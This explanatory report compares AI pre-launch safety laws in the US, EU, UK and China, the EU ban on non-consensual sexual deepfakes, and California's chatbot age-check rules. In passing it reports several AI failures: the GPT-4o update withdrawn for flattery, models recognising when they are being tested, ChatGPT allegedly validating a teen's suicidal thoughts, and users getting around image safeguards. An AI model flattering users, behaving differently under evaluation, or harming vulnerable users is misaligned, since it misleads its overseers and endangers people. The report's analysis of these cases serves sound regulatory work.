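The report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to third parties. Giving the model to outside evaluators for testing doesn't count as deployment, and neither does using it inside the company, however capable it is. Instead, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

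New York, like Illinois, prohibits a large developer from deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company and its offices, major owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the statute doesn't make filing conditional on any finding that the model is safe.

### The EU's Article 55 and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*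 (2025).

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company that signs the code can meet Article 55. A developer may choose another method, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A signatory goes through these steps before release:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must consider four in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others and writes scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.
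2. **Analyse each risk.** It studies past incidents and research, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations can include question sets, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and experiments on how much the model helps people do something dangerous. Some testing must be open-ended, since a fixed set of questions is unlikely to reveal behaviour that nobody expected.
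3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with tiers that it has defined, mainly by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer also leaves a safety margin, because its tests may underestimate the model and users may get round the safeguards.
4. **Release the model, or reduce the risk and start again.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer withholds the model or restricts access, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

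The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. The evaluators must have adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who removed the safeguards.

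The developer then gives the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It also contains the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These let officials judge the scoring themselves, but five is very few. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, five random examples will include a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

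The report is due by release, and the code does not require the AI Office to approve it. A company that the office believes is acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version.

### New features on large platforms

Service C's network has to consider how a generator will affect the platform, as well as how the model behaves. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, a designated very large platform must assess its systemic risks every year and before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The Act doesn't define "critical impact", but a generator that 50 million people could use on a stranger's photograph would surely qualify. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective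 measures against the risks it finds.

The Commission has enforced this duty over a much milder feature. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. It suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before launch. TikTok suspended the rewards and, that August, made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X, including whether the company had assessed Grok's features before deploying them.

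A similar duty is also in force under the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires a company to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment before it significantly changes a service's design or operation. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that Ofcom's investigation of X also covers this duty. Ofcom expects companies to test AI models before deployment, place safeguards on both prompts and outputs, and restrict the manipulation of real people's images. X announced restrictions of this sort on 14 January, two days after the investigation began. Simmons & Simmons expect Ofcom to focus on why X had not built them into the original design.

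Oddly, a new service gets more time than an established one. It has three months to complete its first assessment after coming within the Act's scope. A start-up could therefore launch an image generator and assess it afterwards, while an existing network would have to assess the same generator before launching it.

### China's security assessment and filing

China comes closest to requiring permission to launch a service. Under Article 17 of its generative AI measures, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots, so Service A would need to do both if it launched in mainland China.

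The algorithm filing alone is a modest burden. The company submits information about the algorithm and its own assessment of it, which the general rules allow it to do up to ten working days after launch. Generative AI services also have a separate, much harder filing process. Provincial officials review the company's assessment and test the service, then pass the application to the national Cyberspace Administration. The company normally waits for acceptance before opening the service to the public. An operator that uses a model already on file can follow a simpler registration process.

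A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, set numerical pass marks for the assessment. A national standard largely carried them over in November 2025.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
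| Questions the service should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The general questions cover 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The last check in the table stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics or history.

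Numbers like these are easy to verify, but a service that falls short can sometimes pass by luck. A chatbot that refuses 93% of forbidden questions over the long run would reach 95% in a sample of 300 about one time in ten. The 90% mark also permits 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which is rather lenient for a service with millions of users.

Vietnam requires advance checks for fewer systems. The law firm Cooley reports that high-risk AI systems there must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes.

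### Launching with a known risk

These duties differ most in legal effect when a company finds a problem and wants to launch anyway. Suppose tests show that Service A's new model can substantially help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The safeguards block 97 of every 100 attempts to get this help.

The three state laws set no level of risk that would stop the launch. The developer must publish a summary of its assessment and follow its own framework, if it is already required to have one. If the framework requires stronger safeguards at this level of capability, launching without them is a violation. However, the developer might loosen the framework first. It would then have to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so the public might hear of the change only after the launch. Fear of embarrassment may deter the developer more than the statute does.

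In the EU, a signatory cannot release a model until it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes this judgement itself, but it must defend its reasoning to the AI Office, and the Commission can demand information or order a recall. The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act also require a company to assess and mitigate risks, but not to ask for permission.

In China, Service A would normally have to wait until officials accepted its filing. This gives the state the most control over a launch, but it protects the public only from the risks that officials test for. The 31 risks mostly concern the content of answers, so a model could pass the standard tests and still be dangerous in other ways. The state also needs enough skilled officials to examine each service without long delays.

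### When an update restarts the duty

Six months after launch, Service A's owner updates the model without training a new one from scratch. It fine-tunes the chatbot on users' ratings to make it friendlier, lets it run code, and gives it ten times as much computing time for difficult questions.

The state laws require a new transparency report if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. They don't define the phrase, but the developer's framework must describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough. If the developer looks only for a large rise in scores on biology and cyberattack tests, it might need a new report for the extra computing time but not for the friendlier manner. A developer that counts only large additions to the original training would not need one for any of the three changes.

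The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, gives the company less discretion. It requires a new assessment when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. Examples include material changes in the model's behaviour or capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing time, so all three of Service A's changes could qualify. When a deliberate change undermines that case, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse any parts of the earlier one that remain appropriate. With some exceptions, it must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, which should catch small changes that add up.

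The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, have their own definition of "substantial modification". It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe how a change to a chatbot used to assess creditworthiness could fall outside this definition. In their example, the company rebuilds the index of documents that the chatbot searches three weeks after the assessment, and its rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. Because the model's weights are the same, the change does not trigger a reassessment. Paul and Nandy propose automatic monitoring, in which the least serious warning signs trigger new tests within four hours and a newly emerged capability triggers a full reassessment.

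Under platform laws, a change to the service can matter even when the model stays the same. If Service C's generator starts accepting photographs of real people, its owner should reassess the risks under both the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Pre-launch tests can miss a serious change in a chatbot's manner. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. According to the company, the results of automated tests and a small user trial had looked good before launch, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery.

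A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, more directly compared language models' test results with the results people got when using them. The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

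The problem arose partly because people left out important details or did not act on correct suggestions. Neither standard medical test questions nor tests in which another AI model played the patient predicted this. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, so the gap may be smaller today. The failure of the simulated patients is still a warning for Service B, whose owner might be tempted to test its companion cheaply with simulated teenagers.

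There is less evidence on AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first version lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Two offices are a tiny sample, and the journalists may have tried unusually hard to exploit the system, but a company that releases an agent to the public should expect some users to do the same.

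Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. A model that can tell the difference might behave better under test than in use, although this experiment did not measure that.

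Pre-launch tests can still find serious faults, but these results suggest that a good score deserves limited trust until people have used the service. The EU code partly accounts for this by requiring signatories to keep monitoring a model after release and to give independent evaluators free access to it, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to an existing model. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

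### Rules that companies write for themselves

Critics of the state laws object that these laws hold a company only to its own promises. If a developer promises three outside evaluations before releasing any model above a certain threshold but carries out only two, it breaks the law, while a competitor that promises none and carries out none does not. Such a law can penalise the more ambitious company and encourage both to promise less. Gardhouse and colleagues have a related concern about the EU, where they think companies' wide discretion and role in setting standards could weaken the rules.

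Defenders reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. They add that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that the evidence disclosed under SB 53 can inform later laws. The Chinese standard partly supports this reply, because its pass marks suit a chatbot that answers one question at a time and are much less informative about an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

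However, legislators can set a minimum without fixed technical numbers. The EU code does so in part. It names four risks that every signatory must assess and requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so the standard should rise as methods improve. But each developer still defines its own tiers. The experts who led the drafting asked for regular updates, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. According to the European Commission, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office works on applying the code consistently.

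New York could do something similar without a new statute. Its Department of Financial Services could probably use its rule-making power to define when a developer has substantially modified a model, which would take that decision away from the companies.

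## Preventing sexual images of people who have not consented

The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery gives companies less room to judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable than most pre-launch duties do. A company may not offer an image generator in the EU if it can undress people in photographs and lacks adequate safeguards, even if nobody has complained. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

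### What the EU ban covers

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) protects identifiable people who have not consented, and point (bb) covers sexual material depicting children. Both apply to companies that supply or use an AI system in the EU.

Point (ba) covers only realistic output that shows a person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activity. The European Union's recitals list these parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. Only the person has to look realistic, not the scene, so a believable nude of a real woman standing on the moon is banned, but a cartoon of her is not. A picture of her in a bikini is usually not banned either. This is a notable gap because many of the Grok images that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis.

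Under Article 5(1b), editing an image that is already intimate counts only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening a nude photograph or replacing its background does not count. This exception does not apply to material depicting children.

The depicted person must consent to "that generation or manipulation", so consent to one image doesn't cover another. A woman who posed for a nude photograph has not agreed to a synthetic video based on it. A sentence in a social network's terms of service is unlikely to be specific or explicit enough to count as consent. Companies must also handle consent in line with the GDPR, which lets people withdraw it at any time.

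Article 5(1a) sets different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. A deployer, such as an advertising agency that rents the generator, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. An agency that accidentally generates a nude while editing a swimwear advertisement does not break the ban.

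Most private users fall outside the ban, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A schoolboy who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image can be held liable only under other laws, mainly national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only where somebody makes them accessible to the public and serious harm is likely.

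### Applying the test to Service C

Suppose Service C lets users upload a photograph and describe how to change it. Its owner offers the generator under its own brand, so it counts as a provider. It can work through the test as follows:

1. Could the output fall under the ban? Users can upload photographs of colleagues and neighbours, so the people shown will be identifiable and the results realistic. If the model can draw a nude body, the answer is yes.
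2. Has the depicted person consented? Service C has no contact with the colleague or neighbour, so it has to assume not.
3. Is such output the purpose of the system? The owner promotes the generator for avatars and party pictures, so no. An advertisement that promised to remove clothes would change the answer.
4. Is such output foreseeable and reproducible? After the Grok episode, nobody who runs a photo-editing generator can call this misuse unforeseeable. To see whether it is reproducible, staff upload photographs of adults who have agreed to the test and make 2,000 attempts, using wording that ordinary users might try. Thirty attempts succeed, a rate of 1.5%. That sounds low, but if each attempt is independent, a user who tries 50 times has a 53% chance of getting at least one such image. The owner should treat the output as reproducible.
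5. Are the safeguards adequate? They must reliably prevent the output and also correct misuse that the company observes or that others report. A good filter without anyone to read complaints would meet only half of this requirement.

The result could differ if the network used another company's generator and was only a deployer. It would then break the ban only if it acted for the forbidden purpose, and leaving a faulty tool online out of indifference might not count. The Digital Services Act would still require the network to deal with the risk.

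### What makes a safeguard adequate

The articles don't define "reasonable" or "adequate". According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. "Sufficiently" is also vague, so Service C's owner cannot tell whether a success rate of 1.5% is too high, or whether 0.01% would be acceptable. The articles also require safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood.

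According to the recitals, a company must guard against foreseeable ways around its safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Service C should therefore test its safeguards against indirect requests, such as asking for wet or transparent clothing, and against sequences of small edits that each look harmless. It does not need to plan for an expert who rebuilds the model.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies must therefore comply for at least five weeks without final guidance. The drafts may change, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, so it would be unwise to design a product around a particular sentence in the drafts.

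There is a reasonable case for leaving the standard open, because a fixed success rate would soon be out of date and companies might do no more than meet it. But "state of the art" is an awkward standard when the leading products have weaknesses too. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get round the blocks. A company that copied these safeguards might match the state of the art and still fail to show that they work. Its best protection is probably its own evidence, such as test results from before and after each change and a record of how quickly it acted on reports.

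### The UK's separate offences

UK law deals separately with the person who makes an image and the person who supplies the tool. In England and Wales it is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another adult, or to ask for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, notes that only magistrates' courts can try these offences. Someone who used AI to make a nude image from an adult neighbour's photograph without consent, and showed it to nobody, could be guilty in England but would probably not be covered by the EU ban.

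Under English law, a reasonable belief in consent can also excuse a user who was deceived, for example by a convincing forged message from the person in the picture. The EU ban has no such rule for providers. A provider of a general-purpose generator is judged much more on its safeguards than on what it believed about a particular image.

Making and supplying nudification tools are newer offences. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance published on 15 October, places them in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. This goes beyond the plan the government announced in December 2025, and the guidance suggests that the offences are already in force or soon will be. In January 2026 ministers said the ban was aimed at apps built solely for nudification.

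A ban limited in this way is easier to apply, because a court doesn't have to decide how good a filter should be. But it doesn't cover general-purpose generators, including the kind that caused the Grok scandal. The UK relies on the Online Safety Act for those, though Ofcom has acknowledged gaps in how the Act covers some chatbots. The EU approach covers both kinds of tool but leaves honest companies less certain of what the law requires of them.

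Two US state laws in force since January 2026 resemble the UK approach. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. California's AB 621 lets victims sue anyone who knowingly helps create or spread sexual deepfakes. It also puts pressure on companies, such as hosts and payment processors, that keep a deepfake pornography service running after they receive evidence of what it does. Neither law would easily apply to Service C, because its generator has many other uses.

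South Korea goes further against individuals by punishing people who possess, buy, save or watch sexual deepfakes as well as those who create them, according to Bailie. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice. This would help people whose likeness is used in fake advertisements as well as victims of sexual images. But the right concerns making an imitation public, so it would do little to stop a generator from producing one.

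### How a generator could know that consent exists

The photograph and request a user submits to an image generator don't show whether the person depicted has consented. A checkbox marked "I have permission" records only the user's claim. A company can refuse all requests for sexual images of real people, or it can try to obtain better evidence of consent.

Under a blanket block, Service C refuses to produce any sexual or nude image based on a real person's photograph or name. It never has to judge consent, but its filter still has to recognise the requests. Suppose users make 5 million edits a day and 5,000 of these are attempts to undress somebody. A filter that catches 98% of those attempts and wrongly stops 0.5% of the other edits would let 100 attempts through each day and refuse about 25,000 harmless requests, many of them probably edits to beach or sports photographs. About five in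 six refusals would be mistakes. A stricter filter would let fewer attempts through but wrongly refuse more requests.

When a platform refuses to edit a beach photograph, most users lose little because they can edit it elsewhere. Adults who want sexual images of themselves lose more, because the block applies even when they genuinely consent.

Under a verified-permission system, the person depicted gives consent directly to the company. She scans her face in a live check, proves that she is an adult, and chooses which users may make which kinds of image. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in 2025, used a non-sexual version, in which people recorded themselves and decided who could put them in videos. Within days of the launch, the security company Reality Defender reported that it had fooled the identity check with deepfakes.

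Checking an uploaded photograph against one named person produces far fewer false matches than checking it against everyone who has given permission. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, and 200,000 people have given permission. If Service C compares each photograph with the whole list, a person who is not on the list has about an 86% chance of matching somebody who is. If the user must first name the person whose permission he holds, the software makes one comparison and the chance falls to one in 100,000. In practice, relatives and lookalikes would match far more often than other people.

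Even a perfect face match cannot show that the person consented freely, because a violent partner could be standing behind the camera during the check. The company would also have to keep sensitive biometric data about people who gave permission, and might have to analyse the faces of people who never agreed to the analysis. Yet a company whose product is meant for consensual sexual images has little choice but to run such checks, because it must be able to show that the depicted person agreed.

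Registers of reported images work well against copies of known images. With StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, a victim's own device turns an intimate image into a short digital fingerprint, and participating companies look for matches. The image never leaves the device. Fingerprints of this kind can still match after small changes such as resizing. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, and neither does the ordinary holiday photograph it was made from. A register also depends on the victim finding and reporting the image. Service C should use one to stop people from uploading known images for further editing, but a register alone would not satisfy the ban.

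For a general-purpose generator such as Service C, the blanket block looks like the most defensible choice. Verifying permission would require an expensive system for a use that few of its customers need, and a mistake could seriously harm someone who never used the service.

### Why consent is no defence for material depicting children

Point (bb) contains no consent clause. It takes its definitions from a 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse, which defines a child as anyone below 18. A 17-year-old who uploads her own photograph and asks for a nude therefore cannot make the request lawful by consenting. The law does not treat children, unlike adults, as able to accept the risk that an intimate image will circulate for decades, particularly when an older person may be pressing them to agree.

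Consent would also be the wrong test for synthetic material, because the child shown may not exist. The prohibition covers realistic images of such children, partly because, according to the recitals, the material risks normalising sexual violence against children. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, adds that synthetic images make it harder to identify victims. Investigators may search for a child who does not exist, delaying help for real children.

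The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the finding is still a reason to test, before release, whether a generator can produce such images.

The EU is also revising the 2011 directive. INHOPE reports that Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in June 2026 that covers AI systems designed or adapted to produce abuse material. As of 2 December the deal still needed formal adoption, after which member states would have to write it into their criminal law.

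### How companies can test lawfully

A company would normally show that its safeguards work by trying to defeat them. But if a test produces child abuse material, the company has probably committed a crime, since many countries prohibit creating or possessing such images whatever the motive.

The EU ban's exception for compliance testing, known as the "without right" defence, applies only where national law recognises it. A company with testers in two member states may find that only one state clearly permits the work. It should therefore get written legal advice before testing starts, and the authorities' agreement if possible.

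The UK government announced a more formal scheme in November 2025, as an amendment to a bill then before Parliament. Ministers would authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models under set conditions. The authorised testers could also check for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults. Such a scheme gives testers more certainty than a general defence, which they can rely on only after somebody accuses them, but it may exclude small companies and independent researchers who cannot get authorisation.

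Testers can learn a lot without producing an illegal image. Specialists can compare the training data with fingerprints of known abuse material. Staff can turn off image generation, send forbidden requests to the filter and count how many would have passed. They can also check separately whether a model can draw nude adults and whether it can draw clothed children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. Authorised direct testing is still useful because these tests are indirect. A model might fail to combine the two abilities, or a user might find wording that no tester thought of.

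Tests with adults are simpler but still need care. Point (ba) has no "without right" defence, and a tester who deliberately undresses a stranger in a photograph is using the system for the forbidden purpose. Service C's staff avoid this by using photographs of adults who have explicitly agreed. They could also use invented faces, although a filter may respond differently to a well-known actress.

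### Open-weight models and small websites

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reason to worry about the ban because the AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but wanted legislators to exclude legitimate uses from it. Köver reports that the group warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, fearing that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it.

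Köver replies that the new rules account for this problem. If somebody deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model, the modified system counts as a new one, and that person is responsible for it.

Much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, users could disable the separate safety filter by changing a line or two of code. This change would be hard to call significant, so a developer who relied on such a filter today would take a serious risk. Removing sexual images from the training data offers stronger protection, because a user would have to train the model further to produce them. However, hobbyists share small add-on files that supply this training and take minutes to install. It is unclear whether installing one is a significant modification, and it would help if the final guidelines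 settled this.

A developer may also argue that model weights alone are not an "AI system", the term the ban uses. The Act does distinguish models from the systems built around them. The argument is weaker if the developer supplies the weights with a program that lets people generate images immediately.

Someone who modifies a model may be anonymous or outside the EU. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. These counts include old search results and pages on sites that have since gone offline. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. In another category, covering 22 members, pages placed a link to a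 nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography.

Shultz and colleagues recommend extending the ban to these gateway pages and to the misuse of open-weight models. They would also give duties to app stores, payment providers and web hosts. This seems more promising than placing the whole burden on model developers, because a small website still needs visitors and a way to collect money. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users.

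### Lawful expression

The ban also restricts some expression that would otherwise be lawful. A satirist might want to update "The Emperor's New Clothes" with a photorealistic picture of a naked head of state, but the ban has no exception for satire, even when the joke is obvious. The European Union defends the ban as a narrow limit on free expression because people can still make cartoons, nudes of invented people and images of people who have consented. This argument is fairly convincing for satire, which rarely depends on deceiving anyone about the victim's body.

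Overblocking is a more serious objection. The recitals list mammograms, anatomical simulations and clothes-fitting apps among the lawful uses, and allow doctors to use such tools in an emergency when a patient cannot consent. But a company facing a large fine has a strong incentive to refuse anything that resembles nudity, as the figures for Service C's filter suggest. Specialised medical services can get patients' consent and use a different filter, but an artist who works with photographs of her own body may find that no mainstream generator will accept them, even though the law would permit the result.

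## Checking users' ages and protecting children

Several laws let parents decide how a child may use a chatbot, but these laws work only if the company knows which users are children. California's SB 1119 covers both parental controls and age checks in unusual detail.

### From Adam Raine's death to SB 1119

Legislators named the statute Adam's Law after Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help at home and advised him on methods, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

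An earlier bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. This standard would have been hard to meet, because almost any language model will produce such a reply if a user tries hard enough to get one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products, and promised to work on a replacement.

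Newsom signed SB 243, which applies to users an operator knows are minors. The operator must give them break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. But a company that never asks users' ages knows of very few minors. SB 1119 requires operators to find out their users' ages.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, announced a joint ballot measure with OpenAI. Critics objected to OpenAI helping to write its own regulation, and the two organisations halted the effort. Legislators built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which the state senate approved 39 to 0.

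### Age signals from phones and computers

SB 1119 relies on another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, whose final amendments appear in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). From January 2027 it works as follows:

1. When somebody sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user.
2. It converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
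3. When the user downloads and opens a chatbot app, the operator requests the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The operator treats the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age, unless it has "clear and convincing information" of its own that the bracket is wrong.

Nobody has to check the answer given in the first step. The law expects an adult to give it, but a 14-year-old who sets up his own phone can claim to be 30. An operator that acts in good faith is not liable for a wrong signal, but it can't ignore better evidence. If a mother has entered her son's birth date in the chatbot's family settings, the operator must use that date. The statute doesn't settle whether the operator must also act on a boy's mention of his fifteenth birthday in a conversation.

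Many users will send no age signal at first, because operating-system companies have until July 2027 to ask the owners of existing devices for users' ages. Open-source operating systems are exempt. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2026), legislators dropped a plan to extend the scheme to browsers and websites, so people who use a chatbot only through its website may never send a signal.

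For these users, SB 1119 borrows a test from SB 976, a California law on addictive social media feeds. The operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would require age checks with measurable accuracy, a published report on how well they identify minors, and a way for users to appeal. The notice doesn't give a minimum accuracy.

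The California Department of Justice was still reviewing comments on the proposal in late November 2026, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Operators may therefore have to choose a method before they know the final rules.

### How often age checks are wrong

Self-declared ages are unreliable. In Ofcom research published in 2022, about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave an adult's age. California's age signal may be more reliable because parents often set up their children's devices, but it has no track record yet.

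Other methods estimate age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. It found that the average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1, and that errors were usually larger for women. Yoti, a British company that sells these checks, reports an average error of about 1.3 years for teenagers aged 13 to 17.

Even software with an average error of 1.3 years will judge a person aged 17 and a half to be an adult about 38% of the time, if its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. A company can reduce this by accepting only people the software judges to be at least 21. About 1.6% of people aged 17 and a half would then pass, but about 62% of people aged 20 and a half would have to prove their age another way.

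Age prediction relies on how somebody uses an account, such as the hours they are active. OpenAI began introducing it across ChatGPT in January 2026. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the settings for under-18s, and an adult can correct this with a selfie. OpenAI gave no error rate in its announcement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults, though it may have improved since.

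Suppose Service B, the small companion chatbot, has 200,000 users in California, of whom 30,000 are under 18. If it used a system with that 12% error rate, it would treat 3,600 minors as adults. If the system also misjudged 5% of the 170,000 adults, 8,500 adults would get the children's version and make up nearly a quarter of its users. Service B could catch more minors by making the system more cautious, but it would then misclassify more adults.

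### Service B's two options

Service B's choice between determining ages and giving everyone the children's protections depends partly on how people reach it.

Suppose 160,000 of Service B's users have its app and 40,000 use only its website. Service B requests each app user's age bracket and moves everyone under 18 to the children's version. It checks website users another way, such as by estimating age from a face and using identity documents as a backup. Adults keep the full product. The Department of Justice estimates that age checks under SB 976 would cost the operators with the largest user base an average of $82,707 in the first year. That is about 0.3% of Service B's $30 million revenue, but it doesn't include the cost of building a separate version for teenagers.

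If Service B gives everyone the children's protections instead, its 170,000 adults lose romantic conversation and, by default, the chatbot's memory of earlier talks. They can also use it for only two hours a day. The operator may change the default settings for somebody it actually knows is an adult, but only those settings, so on a literal reading an adult could get the memory back but not romantic conversation. A homework tutoring service could still work under these limits, but a companion service would lose much of what its adult customers pay for.

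This option also has a limited privacy benefit, because it mainly helps services that run only in a browser. The Digital Age Assurance Act requires an operator with an app to request the age signal anyway, and then treats the operator as knowing the user's age bracket. Service B should probably determine ages.

### Assessing risks to children

From July 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, so Service B would need a new assessment before adding voice to its companion chatbot.

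The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive violations of a child's legal privacy rights
- unlawful discrimination.

Service B has to summarise its tests for each harm, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own and any child-safety experts it consulted on new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it has to justify doing so. This is useful because standard questions may miss failures that appear only in long conversations. Service B then has to take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and document them.

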